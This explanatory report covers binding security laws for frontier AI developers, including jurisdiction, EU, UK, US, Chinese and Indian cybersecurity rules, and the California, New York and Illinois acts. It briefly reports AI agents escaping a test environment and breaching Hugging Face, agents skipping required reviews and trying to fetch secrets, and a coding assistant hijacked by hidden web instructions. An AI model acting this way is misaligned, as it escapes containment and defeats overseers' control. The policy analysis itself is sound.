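# Binding security requirements for frontier AI developers and the reach of national law

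## Frontier AI developers and the reach of national law

Binding security requirements for frontier AI developers are legal duties on the companies that build the most capable AI models to guard those models, look for and limit the harm they could do, and tell an authority when something goes wrong. California and the European Union have such laws in force, New York and Illinois have passed theirs, and Australia's government announced in November 2026 that it would propose one. The companies are based in very few countries while people almost everywhere use their models, so much of the subject concerns the old problem in international law of how far one state's rules can reach into another.

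### Who builds the models and who uses them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains one. Lawmakers want a measurable threshold, so several statutes base it on the amount of computation used in training. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, sets the threshold at more than 10^26 computing operations. Some laws add duties for "large" developers only. In New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, "large" means more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The EU AI Act, also in force, has a lower computing threshold for its class of most capable models, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison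 by the Washington think tank CSIS, rates the EU regime as broader than any current US state law in both the models and the harms it covers.

Few companies outside the United States and China exceed California's training-compute threshold. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) applied the threshold to published estimates of training compute as of July 2026. France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere, which both train and release general-purpose models, fell below it. The researchers write that the most capable models come mostly from the United States and China.

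Money and chips explain much of this. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing power, estimated that in May 2025 the United States held about three-quarters of the performance of the world's GPU clusters, the banks of specialised chips on which companies train large models, and China 15 percent. By the estimate of the Carnegie Endowment (2026), America's biggest technology companies will spend some $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026 alone. Private AI investment in 2025 came to $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, The Next Web (2026) reported, though a count of private money leaves out whatever the Chinese state spends. The gap in output is much narrower: Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) counts 59 notable models from the United States in 2025 and 35 from China. ("Notable" is a looser category than frontier.)

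Users of generative AI are distributed quite differently from frontier developers. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) estimates that 17.8 percent of the world's working-age people used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026. The United Arab Emirates led with 70.1 percent, and the United States came 21st with 31.3 percent. The full report, Microsoft (2026), lists Singapore at 63.4 percent, Norway at 48.6 and France at 47.8. Microsoft derives these figures from its own usage data, adjusted for device share and internet access, and they cover any generative AI product, frontier or not. The figures are rough, but the difference between the two distributions is too large for that to matter.

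A country can license or tax what a foreign company sells on its territory, but not the training abroad that gives a model its capabilities. Schwab and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the problem when they describe countries that receive foreign models as governing systems built by companies they "cannot license or tax".

### Three security concerns

The oldest concern is theft of a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's monitoring or restrictions. Nearly all the frameworks that CSIS compared require developers to protect weights against unauthorized access. Of the three concerns, this is the closest to ordinary cybersecurity, because an outsider breaks in and the developer is the victim.

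A model can also do damage while its weights are secure. A customer could ask it to find a vulnerability in a bank's software and write code to exploit it. Securing the weights doesn't prevent this, because the attacker is a user with an account. Anthropic, one of the leading US developers, restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026. The model could reportedly find thousands of vulnerabilities across major operating systems by itself, and CSIS traces a marked rise in the Trump administration's concern about frontier safety to it.

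AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions on computers, can enter someone else's system without being asked to. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and breached the AI platform Hugging Face. Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* traces a wave of investigations and bills to that incident. Such a case may involve no thief or malicious customer. It may not even involve a product, because the developer may be testing an unreleased model. A developer's use of its own model, before or without public release, is called internal deployment, and a law whose duties begin when a model goes on sale may not cover it.

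### Binding, voluntary and "national security" rules

A requirement is binding when it is in a statute or a legal order and an authority can enforce it. Penalties under New York's RAISE Act, for instance, will be up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Companies have also signed several pledges, but nobody can fine them for breaking one. Twenty AI companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024. Six US firms signed a White House commitment in September 2026, which Duball classes as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The Dumfries House Principles followed in December, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google among the signatories LaCasse lists in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

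Most of what governments outside the United States and China have written is also non-binding. Across the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, 22 percent of the relevant provisions are in binding law, and only the EU legally requires model developers to evaluate their models.

Binding requirements are not necessarily stricter than voluntary ones. The voluntary White House pledge includes independent audits, while California's statute leaves outside audits optional and requires a developer only to disclose whether it used them. According to CSIS, the demanding state bills failed, and the ones that passed largely mirror what companies already did.

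The binding rules have baseline controls and reporting deadlines in common. Baseline controls are the minimum security measures a law requires, such as access limits, monitoring and response plans. A reporting deadline is the time a company has to tell an authority about an incident, usually counted from when it became aware of it. The California, New York and Illinois laws require companies to report a "critical safety incident" and the EU AI Act requires them to report a "serious incident", but the two terms do not cover the same events.

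Officials defend many of these rules in the name of national security, which can mean three things. It can mean protecting the developer, so that a rival state does not steal its weights. It can mean protecting everyone else from the model, and the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests unreleased models for such dangers under agreements with the developers. Or it can mean keeping the model from foreigners, as the US government did on 12 June 2026 with an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The last aim can work against the others. Although the model itself has not changed, a foreign hospital that loses access to a model good at finding software flaws may be less safe than before.

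### Making law and enforcing it

International lawyers distinguish the power to make a rule from the power to enforce it. *Jurisdictional, Preliminary, and Procedural Concerns* (2014), a chapter of the American Society of International Law's handbook for judges, defines jurisdiction to prescribe as a country's ability to make its law applicable to persons or conduct, and jurisdiction to enforce as its ability to compel compliance or punish noncompliance. A separate category, jurisdiction to adjudicate, concerns the reach of a country's courts. A country often has jurisdiction to prescribe without jurisdiction to enforce.

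To make law on a matter, a state needs some recognised link to it. The plainest link is territory, so a state may regulate a training run or a data centre inside its borders. A state may also regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they act, so a developer cannot always avoid its home state's law by moving its work abroad. The United States determines a company's nationality sometimes by its place of incorporation, sometimes by its principal place of business and sometimes by both.

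The effects ground is more contested. The American Law Institute's restatement of US foreign relations law, reproduced in H2O's *Territorial Principle*, recognises jurisdiction over conduct that has "a substantial effect" within a state's territory. The idea comes from a 1945 US antitrust case against an aluminium company, and the EU has since relied on it in antitrust cases concerning Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google. Kamminga (2020) notes in *Extraterritoriality* that states do not agree on the ground's precise contents and tend to invoke it in commercial disputes. Two further grounds, injury to a state's nationals and threats to its essential interests, are used mainly in criminal law. The essential interests ground might cover an AI agent that breaks into a government system, but Kamminga regards its limits as ill-defined.

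Offering a product in a country is not on the classic lists of grounds for jurisdiction. It works as an extension of territory, which the EU's highest court has interpreted broadly. In 2011 the court upheld a rule that made foreign airlines surrender emissions allowances for whole flights, including the miles outside Europe, if the aircraft took off or landed at an EU airport. The court reasoned that the EU may require any company that wants to provide services on its territory to meet EU standards. This reasoning is the legal basis for market-access conditions, which a company must meet to offer its product in a country, wherever the company is based. California's law on undisclosed bots, in force since 2019, works similarly. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) explains that its application depends on whether the person communicating with the bot is in California. Ryngaert (2015), in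 *The concept of jurisdiction in international law*, counts the airline rule among the liberal readings of territory that have caused substantial international tension.

The starting point for both powers is still the 1927 *Lotus* judgment of the Permanent Court of International Justice. The French ship *Lotus* had collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing Turkish nationals, and Turkey wanted to try a French national for it. The court left states "a wide measure of discretion" in applying their laws to events abroad. Kamminga and Ryngaert both think this overstates their freedom, since in practice states have to show a sufficient connection. Nobody disputes the court's other holding, that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without a rule that permits it.

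A state can arrest people and seize property within its own borders. Its investigators can work abroad only with the other state's consent. ASIL gives the example that the United States may not seize property in another country to satisfy a US judgment. Otherwise, a state depends on extradition and legal assistance, which other states do not always provide. Ryngaert found it unsettled whether the ban on enforcement abroad without consent also covers remote searches of computers in another country, a question that particularly affects AI companies.

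### One model, four countries

Suppose a company headquartered in state A trains a model there and runs it on servers in state B. A customer in state C gives the model a task, and while carrying it out the model damages a hospital's computers in state D.

| State | What happens there | Ground for applying its law | What its officials can reach at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The company trains the model | Territory, nationality | The company's offices, staff, funds and weights |
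| B | Servers run the model | Territory | The servers and whoever operates them |
| C | The customer uses the model | Territory, through the use and the offer of the product | The customer, and the company's sales in C |
| D | The hospital's computers fail | Effects | Whatever the company owns or sells in D, perhaps nothing |

All four states can claim jurisdiction over the case at once. Ryngaert makes the same point about internet activity in general, where the location of the server, the place of viewing and the place of harm may each support a claim. He finds no rule that gives one state priority. An earlier version of the American restatement asked courts to weigh the interests of the states involved, but in 2004 the US Supreme Court called that exercise "too complex to prove workable".

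State D suffers the damage and is in the weakest position to respond. If the company also sells its model there, D can use those sales as leverage, as C can, which is much of the appeal of market-access conditions for countries without developers of their own. But if the agent escapes while the company is testing an unreleased model, there is no customer, so State C drops out of the example and D may face a company that has never offered anything on its territory. On the effects ground, D could well make a law that covers the agent, but it would have no one to enforce it against. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how governments can regulate AI models in use, conflates the power to make law with the power to enforce it when it says that a domestic regime has no authority over a foreign provider that does not sell into the country.

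### Five views and what divides them

Some people would extend cybersecurity law to give frontier developers the kind of duties that power grids and cloud providers already have. Others favour separate statutes for developers, an approach that AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) traces through California, New York and Illinois. Still others would leave regulation to the country that hosts the developers. The draft federal bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress would go some way towards this in the United States, since it would override (pre-empt) some state laws, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Every country could instead set its own conditions of entry. Australia proposes to do this for all frontier AI companies that wish to operate there, in a plan that is not yet law and is described in Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety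 And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). Finally, governments could agree common rules, or at least mutual recognition, by which one authority accepts compliance with another's rules as compliance with its own.

The choice between existing cybersecurity law and new statutes depends largely on whether the duties cover the incidents that actually happen. A country's conditions for entering its market do little unless it can enforce them on a developer abroad. If it cannot, the law of the country where the developer is based matters most. The remaining dispute is over how much harm overlapping national rules do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* supports points on both sides, noting that incompatible standards can fragment markets and weaken safety measures, but that coordination constrains sovereignty and can take years to negotiate.

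## How national cybersecurity laws work and whether they cover AI developers

In much of the world, the operators of power grids, hospitals, banks and cloud services must already protect their computer systems to a minimum standard and report attacks on them. The first of the five views is that lawmakers should extend these laws to frontier developers, either by adding developers to the list of regulated companies or by interpreting a category already on the list to include them. Britain has gone a long way toward this. In October 2026 its government proposed adding a clause on AI to a cybersecurity bill already in Parliament, but the bill was still not law in early December.

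National cybersecurity laws follow much the same plan everywhere. Legislators identify companies whose failure would hurt other people, set baseline security controls for them, require them to report incidents within hours or days, and let a regulator inspect them, issue orders and seek penalties. Many legislators also protect companies that report incidents, because their lawyers may well advise them not to otherwise.

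### Which companies the laws cover

Cybersecurity laws usually determine which organisations they cover by combining a list of sectors with a size threshold. The EU's NIS2 Directive of 2022 covers medium-sized and large organisations in eighteen sectors, in practice those with about 50 staff or more. Member states had until October 2024 to write it into national law, and several missed the deadline. The directive lists cloud providers and data centres but not AI developers.

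A frontier developer can still fall under another category of NIS2. The directive defines cloud computing as remote access to "a scalable and elastic pool of shareable computing resources", and its preamble includes software offered over the internet. A company that sells access to a model on its servers arguably provides this. NIS2 also covers research organisations that do applied research to exploit the results commercially. This description fits a frontier laboratory fairly well, though the drafters presumably had other institutions in mind. The category matters for foreign companies, because a cloud provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative there if it offers services in the EU, while NIS2 has no such rule for foreign research organisations.

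In the United States, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) leaves the details to a rule that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has proposed but not finalized. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) explains that the proposed rule would generally cover any company in one of sixteen critical sectors that is too large to count as a small business. Those sectors include information technology, so the rule would very probably cover OpenAI and Anthropic, like any other large software company. That could change, because industry and members of Congress have complained about the proposal's breadth. According to Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates*, it is unclear how CISA will respond.

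Cybersecurity rules in India and China apply to such broad categories that there is little doubt they cover AI developers. India's computer emergency response team, CERT-In, issued binding directions in April 2022 that apply to service providers, data centres and companies in general. According to CERT-In's published FAQs, the directions also apply to foreign firms that serve users in India. China's Cybersecurity Law applies to "network operators", meaning anyone who owns or runs a network in China or provides services through one. This includes Chinese frontier developers, as well as ordinary organisations that run websites.

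Other laws let officials designate companies one at a time. Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 covers data storage and processing, but mainly where a provider handles data for government or for another critical operator, and it excludes assets located abroad. A minister can also declare a particular asset critical. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would create a class of "critical suppliers", companies whose compromise could disrupt the economy or society. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), an opinion piece hostile to the government's plans, argues that the bill could reach foreign developers through this class, because the developer of a model used by an energy company or a data centre could count as its critical supplier. That seems plausible for a developer with a contract, but much less so for one whose weights the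 energy company simply downloaded, since the bill as introduced confined the class to firms that supply a regulated body directly.

The bill would also add large data centres to Britain's existing Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations 2018. According to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, the threshold is a computing load of 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if the operator uses the site only for its own needs, and the duties apply to foreign operators that deliver the service in the UK. A developer that ran its own large training site in Britain could therefore come under the bill as a data centre operator, regardless of what it trained there.

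The EU's Cyber Resilience Act regulates products rather than sectors. It covers software and hardware "with digital elements" that a manufacturer puts on the EU market, wherever the manufacturer is based. This includes apps and coding assistants that users install. It also includes the remote processing an app depends on, if the manufacturer designed it, so the act may cover the model on the company's servers. A model that customers use only through an online interface, without installing anything, is probably a service, which would fall under NIS2 if it is covered at all. It is less clear whether the act covers downloadable weights, because it defines software as computer code and weights are numbers that code uses. The European Commission's non-binding guidance on the act, described in Arthur Cox's *Data And Digital Podcast Series* (2026), includes practical tests for when software is a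 product and when a company has placed it on the market.

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | How it covers a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| EU: NIS2 Directive | In force, through national laws | As a cloud provider, perhaps as a research organisation |
| EU: Cyber Resilience Act | In force; reporting duties apply since 11 September 2026, most others from 11 December 2027 | As the maker of an app or other software product |
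| US: CIRCIA | Statute in force; no duty to report until the final rule takes effect | Probably as a large technology company |
| UK: NIS Regulations 2018 | In force | As a cloud provider |
| UK: Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Proposed, in Parliament | As a data centre operator or critical supplier, and under a new AI clause |
| Australia: Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 | In force | Only if it handles data for government or critical operators |
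| Australia: Cyber Security Act 2024 | In force | As a business that pays a ransom, or that volunteers information |
| India: CERT-In directions | In force | As a company like any other |
| China: Cybersecurity Law and incident-reporting measures | In force, the amended law since 1 January 2026 | As a network operator |

None of these laws, except possibly the British clause, covers a company just because it develops frontier models. Australia's government wants a separate AI law to do that.

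### Baseline controls

NIS2 has the fullest set of controls. Article 21 lists ten, including incident handling, backups, supplier security, staff training, encryption, access control and multi-factor login. The measures must be appropriate to the risk, which includes the severity of a possible incident and its effects on society. A regulator could therefore demand more from a company that holds frontier weights than from one that holds customer records, but the directive does not require it to. Cybersecurity inspectors see weights as valuable files, and NIS2 imposes no duty to find out what a model can do, although the damage a thief could cause with it depends on that.

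Australia requires many operators of critical infrastructure to keep a written risk management program that covers cyber attacks, supply chains, physical hazards and personnel. The personnel requirement would suit frontier developers, whose staff may be able to copy model weights. China grades networks by importance, sets stricter protection requirements for higher grades, and requires operators to keep logs for at least six months. India requires companies to keep logs for 180 days. Logs don't prevent attacks, but investigators need them to establish what an AI agent did in the past.

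The Cyber Resilience Act's baseline controls apply to the product itself. From December 2027, manufacturers must ship software without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings, and must handle new vulnerabilities throughout a support period.

CIRCIA requires reporting and record-keeping but sets no baseline security controls. Even after CISA's rule takes effect, a frontier developer with weak protection for its weights would not be in breach of the statute. Covering developers through CIRCIA would therefore impose only part of what NIS2 requires.

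### Reporting deadlines

Both EU laws require reports in stages. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer that becomes aware of a severe incident affecting its product's security must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours of becoming aware, and a final report within a month of that notification. The first two deadlines also apply when the manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, but the final report is then due 14 days after a fix becomes available. NIS2 sets the same 24-hour, 72-hour and one-month deadlines for significant incidents at covered companies. The first report can contain little detail because its purpose is to let the authorities warn others while the attack is still going on.

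Deadlines elsewhere vary widely. China's incident-reporting measures, in force since November 2025, give operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report a serious incident and most other network operators four. India allows six hours after a company notices an incident or is told of one. Australian operators have 12 hours if the incident significantly affects an essential service and 72 if the effect is smaller. Britain's present limit is 72 hours. The proposed replacement, described in Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, would require an initial notice within 24 hours and a full report within 72. CISA's proposal allows 72 hours after a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred, and 24 hours after it pays a ransom.

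The event that starts a reporting deadline may matter as much as the deadline's length. When an incident involves AI agents, a company can have the relevant records for weeks before anyone understands them. If the deadline runs from "awareness" or "reasonable belief", those weeks don't count, so a developer that monitors its agents poorly could report long after an incident without missing the deadline. Laws that require reporting therefore have to require monitoring too.

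### Protection for companies that report

Australia's Cyber Security Act 2024 is one of the clearest examples of what lawyers call limited use. Under the act, a company hit by an attack can volunteer information to the National Cyber Security Coordinator, an official who organises the government's response. The government may use that information only for listed purposes, such as helping the company or warning others. A regulator may not use it to investigate or penalise the company for most civil breaches, and it is not admissible against the company in most proceedings. Similar limits apply to the ransom payment reports that the act requires from businesses with turnover above A$3 million. The protection does not cover criminal offences, and a regulator can freely use the same facts if it obtains them through its own powers.

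CIRCIA's written protections for companies that report go somewhat further. Federal, state and local authorities may not regulate a company using information obtained solely from its CIRCIA report, and nobody may sue a company merely for filing one. Both EU laws contain a weaker rule, that notifying does not in itself increase liability. In China, an operator that took reasonable precautions and reported on time can expect a lighter penalty or none. The CERT-In directions contain no comparable protection.

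All of these protections assume that the reporting company is the victim. A developer whose agent broke into a hospital would be reporting harm to someone else, and perhaps its own negligence. Legislators could still offer it limited-use protection, because an authority learns more from a company that does not fear its own report. But they would then be shielding the party responsible for the harm, and the hospital might reasonably object. Australia's exclusion of criminal matters could also remove much of the benefit, since unauthorised access to a computer is a crime in most countries, whether a person or an AI agent carries it out. Legislators extending cybersecurity law to developers would need to reconsider these protections, because copying the existing text would probably be a mistake.

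### Powers and penalties

Regulators under NIS2 can inspect a company's premises, order security audits, scan its systems and give binding instructions. If a company in the highest category does not comply, regulators can ask for a temporary ban on its chief executive. The maximum fine for that category is at least €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Cyber Resilience Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 2.5 percent, and authorities can order a dangerous product off the market. Britain's bill would set a maximum of £17 million or 4 percent. China's amended Cybersecurity Law raised the top fine to 10 million yuan. Under India's Information Technology Act, the parent statute of the CERT-In directions, an offender can go to prison for up to a year.

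The American statute is much milder. If CISA suspects that a company has failed to report, it can request information, then issue a subpoena, then ask the Attorney General to go to court. The statute sets no fine for failing to report. Australia's fines for late reporting are small, but in a serious incident its government can, with a minister's approval, direct a critical operator to take specified action and, as a last resort, send in its signals intelligence agency to act on the operator's systems. Few other governments have this power.

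Some British legislators would like a power of this kind for AI. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed a "kill switch" amendment to let the state intervene if an AI model malfunctioned or someone turned it into a weapon. The government resisted it, arguing that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off". A British regulator could shut down a model in a British data centre, but copies abroad would keep running.

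### Why extend existing law

Existing cybersecurity laws come with regulators, forms, secure channels and staff who already deal with breaches every week. A new AI authority would need time to build the same things and might face its first serious case before it had finished. Companies also know the existing procedures. These laws fit the theft of model weights well, and every step works as intended.

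Having one authority receive reports from both developers and victims also helps. A hospital attacked by an AI agent will usually report it to the national cybersecurity agency, but may not know that an AI was involved. If the developer had to report to the same agency, somebody there could match the two accounts. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre already receives some reports of AI-assisted attacks. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reported that the centre received more of them in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined.

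Schwab and colleagues found that AI incident reports in their twenty jurisdictions run through channels that governments built for other regimes, as they do in India, Israel and South Korea. Four in five of the bodies they mapped had mandates older than general-purpose AI. India's directions at least include attacks on AI systems in CERT-In's list of reportable incidents. In South Korea an online service reports an intrusion under the country's older network law, and in Israel the holder of a database reports a severe breach to the privacy regulator. The weakness of this arrangement is that the older laws require the hospital, bank or app company to report, but usually not the developer of the model.

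Speed is a less certain advantage. Britain moved quickly, at least at first. Ministers tabled their AI clause on 19 October 2026, and by late November the House of Commons was debating the bill with an AI clause in it. A separate AI bill would have taken much longer. The United States has been slower. Congress passed CIRCIA in March 2022, CISA published its proposed rule in April 2024, and the agency was still holding town halls to collect opinions in June 2026 (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026, *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*). It missed its September target and sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October. Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026) puts the number of organisations the proposal would cover at about 316,000, which helps explain the delay. The rule will probably take effect in early 2027, nearly five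 years after the statute.

Amending a law is quick when Parliament or Congress writes the duty into the statute. Britain's AI clause leaves most of the detail to later regulations, so the delay may come at that stage instead.

### Whose systems the laws protect

The main objection to the first view is that these laws mainly address harm to a company's own systems and services. NIS2 obliges a company to manage risks to the systems "which those entities use for their operations or for the provision of their services", and to report an incident only if it has a significant impact on the company's own services. CISA's proposal similarly defines an incident as one that "actually jeopardizes, without lawful authority" an information system or the information on it, and its tests for whether an incident is substantial mainly concern the reporting company's own systems and operations.

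In the earlier example of the model that damages a hospital's computers, the hospital has had an incident and must report it if its country's law covers hospitals. But the developer's servers are running, nobody has stolen its data, and its customers have noticed nothing, so on an ordinary reading of NIS2 it has nothing to report. The same is true if a customer with a valid account deliberately uses the model to write the attack.

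An agent that escapes from a test environment is a closer case, because it has bypassed controls on the developer's own network, and a regulator could call that a compromise of the network's integrity. The American definition also requires that the agent acted "without lawful authority", which is debatable when the developer started the agent and gave it its task. Even if the regulator won this argument, the report would be about the failed isolation and would include the damage to outsiders as an aggravating detail.

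The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached a similar conclusion about British law. Its report *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, identifies ten gaps in the country's safeguards, including weak controls on internal deployment and containment and the absence of mandatory incident reporting. Although ministers had tabled their AI clause a month earlier, the committee called for a separate AI Safety and Security Bill. It also wants a new regulator with power to pause dangerous training and testing, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Several of the ten gaps, such as whistleblower protection, are outside the normal scope of cybersecurity law, so the list overstates that law's failure, but the gaps in containment and reporting are directly relevant.

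Another weakness is that NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act make reporting near misses voluntary. Jack Miller, whose company HelmGuard sells AI security, expects little more from the British bill. He says that when HelmGuard began monitoring its own agents, it found that they had changed colleagues' code, skipped required reviews and, in one case, tried to fetch secrets from live systems. The company's defences stopped that attempt, so no incident occurred. HelmGuard benefits if businesses worry about such events, but a reporting duty that begins only after damage would still miss the events that could have given the earliest warning.

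### How far the Cyber Resilience Act and China's rules answer the objection

The Cyber Resilience Act reaches beyond the manufacturer's own network, because one of its definitions of a severe incident covers malicious code that gets into the systems of a product's user. If an attacker hijacked a coding assistant through instructions hidden in a web page and used it to run malware on customers' machines, the developer would have 24 hours to send a warning. This reporting duty has been binding since September 2026 and goes well beyond what NIS2 would require of the same company.

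It does not reach the hospital, which is not a user of the product. The act's essential requirements come closer, because they include a duty to minimise the harm a product does to the availability of services on other devices or networks. Lawmakers had in mind cheap connected gadgets that criminals use to flood websites with traffic, but the wording would fit an AI agent that knocks a stranger's server offline. The duty applies only from December 2027 and covers only availability, so an agent that copied patient records without disrupting any service would fall outside it. The act also applies only to products on the market, so a developer testing an unreleased model internally has no duties under it for that model.

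China's incident-reporting measures define an incident by its damage to networks, systems or data and its effect on the state, society or the economy, so human error and software defects count as well as attacks. But the duty to report falls on the operator that has the incident, so a Chinese hospital would have to report an incident in its own systems. The amended Cybersecurity Law has a new article on AI that commits the state to support research and to strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision, but the article sets no specific duty for developers.

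A separate Chinese regulation, the Interim Measures for generative AI services, goes further. Since August 2023, a provider that discovers a user doing something illegal with its service must restrict or suspend the user, keep the records and report to the authorities. A provider that finds its model producing illegal content must stop it, correct the problem, if necessary by further training, and report that too. These duties concern what a model does to other people, and China imposed them years before most countries discussed the matter. The duties are also political, because "illegal content" in China includes a great deal of speech that other countries protect. The regulation covers only services offered to the public in mainland China and expressly excludes companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. Internal deployment is therefore exempt, as it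 is in the EU.

### Britain's AI clause

Britain's clause is the most direct attempt so far to fix a cybersecurity law by amending it. According to Miller's *Cyber security*, it lets the government gather information when the "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent causes an incident. The power therefore depends on how the agent behaves, and the victim could in principle be anyone. Miller adds that many people see the Hugging Face breach as the reason for the clause.

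Accounts of the power's scope differ. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a power to learn how AI security incidents happen and to prevent their recurrence, with regulations and a consultation with industry to follow. Smith, who wrote before the Commons debate, sees a very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and punish those that refuse. A power to demand information could become something like what Smith describes if ministers wrote the regulations broadly. On either account, the government would decide whether to use the power, and a developer would have no automatic duties after an incident until regulations set out what it had to report, to whom and how fast.

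The government did not accept peers' proposals to take the bill further. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* describes amendments by Lord Tarassenko on statutory powers for the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models with their developers' consent. Lord Birt proposed a single Office for Cyber Resilience because he thought a bill covering twelve sectors left out too much of the economy. The government rejected the single regulator and kept the sector-by-sector model of 2018, in which Ofcom, the communications regulator, would take on data centres. It is not obvious which existing regulator would supervise a company whose model all twelve sectors use.

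In the November debate, Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP, asked the minister for an example of an incident that the AI clause would cover. He replied that he might have to write to her.

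## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

The second view is that frontier developers need their own statutes, and three American states have passed them. California's SB 53 is already in force. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) take effect on 1 January 2027, though some of the Illinois duties start a year later. These acts regulate a company because of the model it builds, so they apply whether or not it counts as a cloud provider. They also cover internal deployment, which cybersecurity law mostly does not, but they set hardly any security standards.

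The three acts have a common origin. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill, SB 1047, and convened a group of experts. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) set out an approach of "trust but verify", and SB 53 followed from their work. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly called SB 53 "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and in March 2026 signed an amendment that replaced the original text with one that closely follows California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three as using the same core template.

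### Which companies the acts cover

All three acts cover a company as soon as it starts training a model meant to use more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes any later training that refines the model, so a company can also become covered when further training takes a smaller model past the threshold. The definition does not settle whether a company that further trains another firm's open model must count the computing that firm used.

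All three laws also set the same revenue threshold for "large" developers, $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates' revenue counts towards it, so a laboratory inside a big technology group is large even if it sells nothing itself. Investment does not count, so a new company could raise billions, train a model above the compute threshold and still escape most of the duties.

Smaller frontier developers must still publish a basic report when they release a model, avoid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents. However, the civil penalties in all three acts apply only to large developers. A small developer that concealed an incident would break the law without risking a fine, unless the state's Attorney General found another statute to use.

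The acts differ in their territorial reach. New York's, as published on the State Senate's website, applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". A company in California or Shanghai whose chatbot New Yorkers use would therefore be covered. The word "operating" probably also covers an unreleased model running on a server in New York, and perhaps an agent that acts on somebody's computer there. Illinois's act uses similar words, but only in its section on registration. California's SB 53 has no clause on territorial reach, at least in the unofficial copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). This matters little for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which have their headquarters in California, but a Chinese developer with Californian users and no office in the state could argue that the act does not apply to it.

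New York and Illinois also bar a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. This condition on market access is easy to meet. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people, and neither act lists grounds for rejecting a complete one. Developers must renew it every two years in New York and every year in Illinois. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

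### What the law requires and what the company decides

A large developer's main duty is to write a "frontier AI framework", publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how it reduces that risk, how it protects model weights and how it handles incidents. The acts leave most of the content to the company. California and Illinois require it to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one.

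Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff, point out that the commitments in a published framework are legally binding. Suppose one developer writes that two named officers must approve every copy of its weights, and another writes that it follows good industry practice on access. If an engineer copies the weights with only one approval, the first company has violated the statute and could be fined, while the second might have violated nothing. Developers therefore have a reason to keep their frameworks vague, which New York's requirement for detail should partly counter.

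| Subject | What the acts require | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|
| Weight security | Describe the practices that protect unreleased weights, and follow them | Which controls to use, and against which attackers |
| Dangerous capabilities | Describe how it defines and assesses risk thresholds | Where the thresholds are |
| New releases | Publish a transparency report by the time of release | How to test the model |
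| Internal use | Send the state summaries of risk assessments, by default every three months | How to assess the risk |
| Outside evaluators | Disclose how far they were involved; in Illinois, hire an auditor each year from 2028 | In California and New York, whether to use any |
| Incidents | Report four defined kinds by a deadline | Whether an event fits the definition, at least initially |
| Whistleblowers (California and Illinois) | Do not retaliate; large developers must run an anonymous internal channel | How the channel works |

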